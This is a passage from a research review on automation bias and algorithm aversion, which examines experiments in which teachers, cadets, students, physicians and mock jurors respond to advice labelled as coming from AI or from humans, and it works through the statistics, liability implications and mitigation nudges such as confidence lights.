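When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' remaining error was 22% larger if they thought the mark came from an AI. That percentage is based on a small difference, 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for teachers' age, subject and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

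For lenient marks, the difference went the other way and could easily be due to chance. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result. But the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the label on lenient marks, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 0.41 points, which is larger than the effect for harsh marks. The difference between the two cases was significant in a model that combined them.

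The results for the colleague's marks support Zwaan and colleagues' objection. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, even though the list of correct answers made the right mark easy to work out. Most of the error therefore occurred whichever label the teachers saw. It is unclear how much of the error came from the proposed mark, because no group marked the exercise without one. Some teachers may have preferred not to give two points for each correct answer.

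### Why harsh AI marks survived

After marking, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and sense of responsibility, and how well they could follow its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect was associated with a change in each rating. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and responsibility for about 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately.

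Teachers may have let the AI's harsh marks stand because people take strictness as a sign of competence, so the AI seemed able and accountable. When the marks were lenient, teachers rated the AI below the colleague on all five qualities, and these lower ratings were associated with smaller errors. Doubts about the AI may have led teachers to correct its lenient marks more fully.

The explanation for harsh marks doesn't fit all the reported ratings. The paper links the AI label to higher perceived ability in one passage, but reports in another that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both cases. If the second statement is right, the 73% requires that teachers who thought less of the grader made larger errors, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to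 fit the mark they chose.

On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers were neutral on whether AI can grade fairly (0.03) and somewhat unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). About three-quarters of the written comments expressing reservations were about moral matters, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or family circumstances. People can doubt a system in general and still follow it in a particular case, as did the pilots who distrusted a lone fire warning on paper but obeyed it in the simulator.

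The effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. In the university's statement, Megalokonomou calls it counterintuitive that the people expected to be the most capable users deferred most. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups hardly differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups.

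### Identifying aircraft with an AI or an analyst

Military crews have made fatal errors both by relying on automation and by rejecting it. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). In 1988, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output and shot the airliner down (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

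Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 lay adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

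In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers most often after advice from a highly trained human. When both the human and the AI were still in training, participants followed the AI more often. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a human beginner. Participants' preference therefore depended on the adviser's stated quality, which is evidence against a general preference for machines.

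Overall, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how often they switched when the advice disagreed with them, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers. If participants switched only when the advice disagreed, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

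### The curve linking AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn also examined how reliance on the AI varied with people's background in AI, a score from 0 to 1 that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. This pattern would resemble the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

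In the statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. The fall is less certain than the rise because the published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, roughly the highest score in the data, they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

The background score at which switching peaks is also uncertain. The model's coefficients imply a peak at about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so in the model more background was associated with more switching for most participants. The unadjusted averages peak at a lower score, near the typical score of about 0.2.

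The curve counts switches to both right and wrong advice, so a high point on it isn't necessarily a high point for automation bias. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be choosing better than someone who switches 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn report more direct evidence for people who had done poorly in the practice rounds. In this group, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That fits the idea that knowledge helps people judge advice, although people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

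### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, who will become US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 lay participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows how often each group changed an answer.

| Answers changed after advice from | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
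| An AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| A human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| An extensively tested and trained source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| A source still being tested and trained | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source had completed extensive testing and training. Whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Members of the public in this comparison showed no clear response to either description.

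These percentages are lower than the overall rates elsewhere in the paper, where cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice and the public changed 23%. This is probably because each figure in the table is a share of all rounds, including those with the other kind of adviser. Counting only the rounds with the given kind of adviser would roughly double every figure, so cadets would have changed about 17% of their answers for a well-tested source and 9% for one still in testing. The comparisons between rows still hold, because each kind of adviser appeared in about the same number of rounds.

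The choice of denominator matters more for errors. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They found that cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time.

| Denominator | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
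| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model's estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Even the second row includes rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice changed a correct answer about 11% of the time for cadets and 35% for the public.

The paper's rates of algorithm aversion, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public, have a more serious problem. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so these rates would mean that both groups rejected about nine-tenths of its correct advice. That can't be right for cadets, who usually identified aircraft correctly on their own. The researchers seem to have counted people as rejecting correct advice whenever they didn't change their answer, even if they had agreed with the AI from the start. The similar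 rates therefore don't show that cadets and the public were equally averse to the AI.

Cadets made fewer commission errors than the public, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training was the reason. The public got 52% of practice answers right, little better than guessing between two options, so many of them had good reason to follow an adviser. Kahn and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Cadets also scored higher on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), though background did not predict who followed wrong advice after the model accounted for other differences. The public also took the survey earlier, in 2022, before chatbots became common, and in nine countries instead of one.

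This error analysis also can't resolve Zwaan and colleagues' objection, because it covers only advice from the AI. It would have to include the rounds in which a human analyst gave the same wrong advice to show whether AI misleads cadets more than people do.

### Students reading cyber threat reports

An AI label can also make people less willing to agree. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) asked 57 computer science master's students to assess eight Dutch National Cyber Security Centre reports on software flaws. Each report came with a recommendation to rate the chance of an attack as medium or high. The researchers attributed half the recommendations to a human analyst and half to an algorithm. They also reversed half of all the recommendations to contradict the centre's own rating.

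The odds that students disagreed with a recommendation were about 1.9 times as high when it came from the algorithm as when it came from the analyst (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). For example, if they disagreed with 35% of the analyst's recommendations, they would disagree with about 51% of the algorithm's.

The labels differed in the credentials they gave as well as in whether the source was human. The analyst had "over 15 years of experience in the field", while the algorithm was an established one with "high accuracy scores". Students could reasonably have found the analyst's credentials more convincing, since the label gave no figures for the algorithm's accuracy. The result may therefore reflect the credentials as much as any dislike of algorithms.

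The students also had trouble telling good recommendations from bad. They disagreed only slightly more often with the reversed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with some security experience were more willing to agree but showed no sign of being better at spotting wrong recommendations. When asked directly, students rated the algorithm's recommendations and the analyst's as equally biased, so a questionnaire about bias would not have revealed the difference in how often they agreed.

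These participants were students, so the result may not apply to experienced analysts. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Whyte that included military professionals. Participants were averse to algorithmic intelligence in a cyber conflict scenario unless they believed humans were involved, even though the information was the same in both cases.

The label experiments don't show that professionals generally defer to AI more than to people. Working teachers did so when a mark was too harsh, cadets made little distinction, and students preferred the human analyst. Earlier experiments with lay participants also found that the preferred source changed with the task. The label matters in some settings, but researchers can't infer its effect from a study in which only an AI gave advice.

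### Physicians with a chatbot or their usual resources

Other trials compare AI with the resources professionals normally use. They test whether access to AI makes people more accurate, rather than whether people defer to it.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to two groups. Both could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Specialists who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

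Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about 80 seconds less on each case, though that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That gap led to further trials, including Everett and colleagues' trial of a customised GPT-4. Their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, cites Goh and colleagues' result as the reason for the study. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial, which ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All participants had training in using language models, and the researchers then randomly gave some of them access to one alongside conventional resources.

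| | American trial | Trial in Pakistan | Trial with customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| Score without the model | 74% | 43% | 75% |
| Score with the model | 76% | 71% | 82% to 85% |
| Score of the model alone | 92% | About 83% | 87% |
| Share of the gap closed | 11% | 71% | 58% to 83% |

The last row shows how far physicians' scores moved from their unaided level towards the model's own score when they had access to the model. The trials differed in their physicians, models and procedures, and the American figures are medians, so small differences in this row mean little.

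The gain in Pakistan was much larger, at 27.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), partly because the physicians without the model scored much lower there. Physicians with the model scored similarly in both countries. The trial doesn't show that training produced the gain, because the group without the model received the same training. To test the training, researchers would need to give the model to untrained physicians as well.

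The trial of planted errors tested AI-trained physicians in the same country. If they too would have scored about 43% without AI, then even the group whose advice contained errors did far better with ChatGPT, scoring 73%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

### Why a gain in accuracy doesn't measure deference

Goh and colleagues' findings can't establish that the American result was due to algorithm aversion, with physicians ignoring better answers from the model. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, but the published analysis doesn't include a count of how often they rejected a correct answer from it.

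Some physicians may never have seen the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues tested the model with a prompt they had refined over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own prompts and many had little experience with chatbots. The researchers suggest that better prompts might have helped, although their trial didn't test this. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Points were given for listing up to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and a model can complete every part of such an answer without running short of time.

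A large gain in accuracy is equally poor evidence of strong deference. Suppose a physician is right in half of all yes-or-no cases and accepts half of any advice that contradicts their answer, whatever its source. If their mistakes are unrelated to those of the source, the formula used earlier for final accuracy gives these results:

| Source of advice | Accuracy of the source | Contradicting advice accepted | Physician's final accuracy |
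|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| AI | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The physician's final accuracy is ten points higher with the AI, but the physician defers to both sources equally. Researchers who saw only the final accuracy might conclude that the physician trusted the AI more.

AI can also improve results without people deferring to it much, if they can check its suggestions on the spot. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. Doctors can examine each marked spot immediately, so the software may help mainly by directing their attention to growths they would have missed. Physicians usually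 can't check a chatbot's diagnosis as quickly.

To test deference directly, researchers could show physicians the same wrong statement in a chatbot's answer, a reference article or a message from a colleague. They would also need to present the same correct statement through each source and include a group that received no advice. If physicians accepted the wrong statement equally often from all three sources, the harm would come from wrong information in general. If they accepted it more often from the chatbot but accepted the correct statement equally often from every source, that would be strong evidence of a bias specific to AI.

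## How experience, effort and liability affect deference

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, and the most experienced mammogram readers handled wrong suggestions better than their juniors did. This may be because experienced people are better at telling good advice from bad, are more confident in their own answers, or resist advice of any kind.

| What experience brings | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Where the effect appears |
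|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in judging advice | Fewer | More | In most cases |
| Confidence without extra skill | Fewer | Fewer | Where the person feels sure |
| General resistance | Fewer | Fewer | Even where the person feels unsure |

Skill can also raise people's final scores without changing how they treat advice, because those who start with more right answers usually finish with more.

### Diagnosing ear infections

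In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. They asked participants to look at 21 images of children's eardrums and decide whether each showed an acute infection, fluid without an acute infection, or a normal ear. Participants then saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the probabilities so that they favored the correct diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

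The study used two ratios, and a value of 1 on either means an even split:

- Automation bias: of the right first answers that met wrong advice, the number abandoned divided by the number kept (174/148, or about 1.2).
- Detrimental algorithmic aversion: of the wrong first answers that met right advice, the number left uncorrected divided by the number corrected (746/784, or about 0.95).

| | Medical students | Up to 5 years' experience | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
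|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Automation bias | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, as a share of right answers abandoned | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Detrimental algorithmic aversion | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| The same, as a share of wrong answers left uncorrected | 52% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the three wrong-advice images, without AI | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
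| Accuracy on the same images, with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Both ratios fell with experience, as we would expect if experienced doctors were better at judging advice. But wrong suggestions did mislead the most experienced group, contrary to what Hedman and colleagues write. These doctors abandoned nearly half of their right answers, and their accuracy on the three images fell by 20 points, about as much as the students' did (18 points). Their lead over the students on those images was 21 points before they saw any advice and 19 points afterward.

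The evidence on wrong advice is also limited because only three images came with it. On those images, the most experienced group started with about 57 right answers and the students with about 77, so the difference between 47% and 58% could be due to chance. The difference in corrections is based on many more answers, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its counts of individual decisions imply that participants were right 70% of the time with the AI, but it reports 75% elsewhere.

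### Deciding whether to refer a child for autism

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each read the notes on four children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software suggested a diagnosis and underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of decisions that agreed with an earlier expert diagnosis.

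| Correct decisions | No support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 42 (66.7%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

The fall from 62.5% to 40.0% rests on ten decisions made with wrong support from the software and could easily be due to chance. Trained clinicians made all four of the correct decisions, and trainees made none. This difference was significant in the researchers' own test, but there would be a 7% chance of it if the four correct decisions had fallen at random among the ten. The ten decisions also concerned only two children. The notes on one of them included a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested otherwise.

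Trained clinicians were less accurate with correct support from the software than with none. Leroy and colleagues suggest that these clinicians resisted the software even when it was right, but nobody recorded a first answer before the support appeared, so we can't tell whether they rejected good advice or would have made the same mistakes alone. Trainees' confidence rose from 0.70 without the software to 1.15 with it, on a scale from 0 to 2, although their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Trained clinicians' confidence hardly changed.

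### Skill, confidence or resistance?

Comparing men and women in the ear study helps separate confidence from skill, because men were more confident without the AI (4.1 compared with 3.8 on a six-point scale) but not significantly more accurate. Both groups abandoned about 55% of their right answers after wrong advice, but men left more of their wrong answers uncorrected after right advice (55% compared with 45% for women). Higher confidence was therefore associated with more missed corrections but not with better resistance to wrong advice, although men and women may have differed in other ways too.

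Roser and colleagues similarly found that, among endoscopists looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, experts made no better use of the AI's advice than non-experts but were more confident, whether or not the AI was right. The two groups were not very far apart in experience. The experts averaged 15 years of practice and 33 treated cases, and the non-experts ten years and 19 cases.

The dermatologists came closest to resisting AI advice in general, keeping most of their first answers, right or wrong. But they were compared with lay people judging art, so the difference may come from the task.

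In daily practice, experience may matter less than personal habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between radiologists' experience and how often they agreed with an AI about blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, a rough sign of attention. Radiologists who checked about a quarter of the alerts this way accepted 91% of positive findings, while those who checked 8% and those who checked 45% both accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI and the 45% group examined its findings closely, which would mean that ignoring the AI and checking it carefully can produce the same rejection rate.

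More skilled doctors can also be right to defer less. Suppose an AI is right in 86% of yes-or-no cases and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. When the two disagree, the AI is right 72% of the time if the doctor's own accuracy is 70%, but only 41% of the time if the doctor's accuracy is 90%. The most experienced doctors in the ear study were far less accurate than that. When only the doctor or only the AI was right, it was the AI about three-quarters of the time. These doctors would have gained by deferring more, but they had not been told how accurate the AI was.

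To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to compare people who are equally accurate without help but differ in experience, and record their confidence in every first answer.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Accepting an AI's answer usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right answer and explaining the change. Suppose a reviewer thinks catching an error is worth five minutes of work. If an objection takes one minute, it is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. If it takes three minutes, the chance has to be above 60%.

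Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of the extra work of correcting AI errors on 2,784 online crowdworkers, who were not domain experts. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the correct value. The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

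Participants who had to enter a value objected less often, so they accepted more wrong figures (over-reliance) but rejected fewer right ones (under-reliance). Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, though looking for the correct value may also have shown some participants that the AI's figure was right.

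The balance would be different if missed errors did much more harm than unnecessary objections, as they often do in medicine. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to justify rejecting an AI's recommendation, but they can't tell from their experiment.

Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Lack of knowledge may have been a larger obstacle than lack of motivation. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Seeing three right or three wrong figures at the start didn't affect later answers either, unlike in the experiments where early impressions lasted.

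People's opinions of AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a questionnaire about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate than those with more favourable views, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic correctly judges 75% of both right and wrong figures, while an enthusiast accepts 85% of right figures but catches only 60% of wrong ones. If four of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is more accurate (75% compared with 71%). If one in 20 is wrong, the enthusiast is more accurate (84% compared with 75%).

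A heavier workload may be one reason that rejections of the AI's positive findings fell in the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied. Over the same period, the average radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the AI. Pathologists also relied somewhat more on AI when under time pressure.

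### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Doctors may also defer because they fear a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) describes a study of this risk by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. The participants were members of the public, not radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

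The study had 652 participants for one case and 682 for the other. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
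|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was about 17 points higher when an AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed than when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the bleed, it made no significant difference.

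The jurors' reaction was partly reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist working alone never had. The effect of the error rates is harder to justify. Jurors in the brain bleed case sided with the patient much less often when they were told that half of the AI's positive results were wrong. But a warning from such an AI still means a 50% chance of bleeding, which is a strong reason to look again.

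The study doesn't show that jurors punish all disagreement with AI. In every version, the radiologist was wrong and the patient suffered harm, and none described a doctor who harmed a patient by acting on a false alarm.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI and then again with it, although the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

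### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

Other experiments used treatment decisions instead of missed findings. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter in Germany because courts there rely heavily on medical experts. The study repeated and extended the experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

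Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
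| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that when the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. They conclude that the law leaves doctors some discretion in such cases. But doctors who rejected that advice gave the standard dose, which participants may have favoured regardless of what the AI recommended. Among doctors who gave the same dose, participants rated those who disagreed with the AI less favourably than those who agreed with it. The difference among American adults was 0.42 points for either dose. The German results were less consistent, with a significant difference only for the standard dose among the general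 public and only for the unusual dose among physicians.

These drops in the ratings are small, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The ratings also came from a single invented case, and participants didn't give verdicts.

### When deference protects the doctor but harms the patient

A legal penalty for disagreeing with AI can make deference safer for a doctor even when it is worse for patients. Suppose an AI flags bleeding on the scans of 1,000 stroke patients, and a careful radiologist thinks there is none, but 100 of them really have a bleed. Overriding the AI and giving all 1,000 a clot-dissolving drug will seriously harm those 100. Deferring to the AI and withholding the drug will leave 180 of the other 900 with a serious disability that the drug would have prevented.

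Suppose also that half of the patients harmed by the drug sue, but only a third of those harmed by going without it do, because that harm is harder to recognise. Jurors side with the patients who went without the drug half the time. For the patients harmed by the drug, the table uses the mock jurors' rates in the brain bleed case, 56.3% without AI and 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed. All the other numbers are invented.

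| Per 1,000 patients | Radiologist overrules the AI | Radiologist follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seriously harmed | 100 | 180 |
| Lawsuits | 50 | 60 |
| Lawsuits lost, without a penalty for disagreeing | 28 | 30 |
| Lawsuits lost, with the penalty | 36 | 30 |

Overruling the AI harms 80 fewer patients than following it. Overruling would also be legally safer for the radiologist if there were no penalty, but the penalty makes following the AI legally safer.

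The radiologist may also be able to choose a middle option, such as ordering another test. Bernstein told Axios he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which can raise costs and make patients anxious. But a penalty for disagreeing with the AI could help patients when doctors reject too much good advice, as the endoscopists did.

Doctors also fear being blamed for deferring to AI. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians worried that relying on an AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One was also unsure how recording whether they accepted the AI's advice would affect their liability.

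Greater liability may either reduce or increase doctors' use of AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which doctors may use AI too little at intermediate levels of liability, because legal risk dominates their decision. At high levels they may use it too much, because liability also gives the AI company a stronger reason to make its system accurate.

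Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist so far. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The mock trials measure how jurors might react, but researchers have not yet shown how much fear of such verdicts changes what doctors do.

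## What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

Warnings, delays and confidence signals can make people reject more of an AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. Whether they improve decisions depends on the size of both effects and on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the expert.

### Counting both kinds of advice

Suppose an expert and an AI disagree on a set of yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time. The expert accepts the AI's answer 70% of the time when it is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong. A safeguard cuts these rates to 60% and 30%.

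| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Final accuracy before | Final accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 62% | −4 points |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| 30% | 56% | 67% | +11 points |

In the top row, without the safeguard, the expert accepts 56 correct answers and rejects 10 wrong ones out of every 100 disagreements. With the safeguard, the expert accepts 48 correct answers and rejects 14 wrong ones. The acceptance rate falls by twice as many percentage points for wrong advice as for correct advice, but accuracy still falls because correct advice is four times as common.

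If w is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice and c is the fall in acceptance of correct advice, the safeguard raises accuracy only when the AI is right in less than this share of disagreements:

w / (w + c) = 20 / (20 + 10) = two-thirds

An experiment can easily mislead researchers about a safeguard's value. Suppose the expert alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 79% of the time, close to the top row. If researchers test the same expert with advice that is wrong half the time, the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements. The safeguard would look very successful in the experiment but make decisions worse in practice.

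Accuracy gives every error the same weight. In the top row, the safeguard prevents four errors per 100 disagreements and adds eight. A hospital might still want the safeguard if the errors it prevents are more than twice as harmful as the ones it adds.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who also led the earlier trial with errors planted in ChatGPT's diagnoses. In the 2026 trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

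One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

- Red: the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
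- Orange: the average is above that level but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% produce a red light because their average, about 82%, is lower. Three ratings of 95% produce an orange light. Green requires all three ratings to be 100%, so many sound recommendations probably had an orange light.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues made physicians reject good advice. The table shows three ways that average could have arisen, and what each would mean if only one recommendation in ten contained an error.

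| Effect on the three faulty cases | Effect on the three correct cases | Average in the trial | Average with one error in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| +15.2 points | None | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| +20.2 points | −5.0 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

The middle row is what we would expect if the cues only helped physicians catch errors. In that case, most of the benefit would disappear in ordinary use because there would be fewer errors to catch.

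Physicians might also start to ignore red lights when errors are rare, because a larger share of the lights would be false alarms. Suppose the rating models give a red light to 80% of faulty recommendations and 15% of sound ones. If half the recommendations are faulty, as in the trial, 84% of red lights are correct. If one in ten is faulty, only 37% of red lights are correct.

Planted errors may also be easier for the rating models to detect than real ones. If the researchers changed a correct ChatGPT recommendation, GPT-5.1 had a good chance of detecting the error. A model may well give its own mistake a high confidence rating, and models from other companies may make the same mistake. The trial could have avoided this by using cases that ChatGPT really got wrong, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms.

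The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights. Physicians learn from the figure that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but only the lights give them evidence about where those mistakes are. If the lights produced the gain, physicians may have been as inclined to trust a machine as before and done better because they had a second machine opinion, which they could also rely on too much.

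### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A general warning takes much less effort to provide than a case-by-case signal. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, all with lay participants. Participants imagined being clinicians and classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. They judged 60 samples with an AI's recommendation, then 25 without it. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colours.

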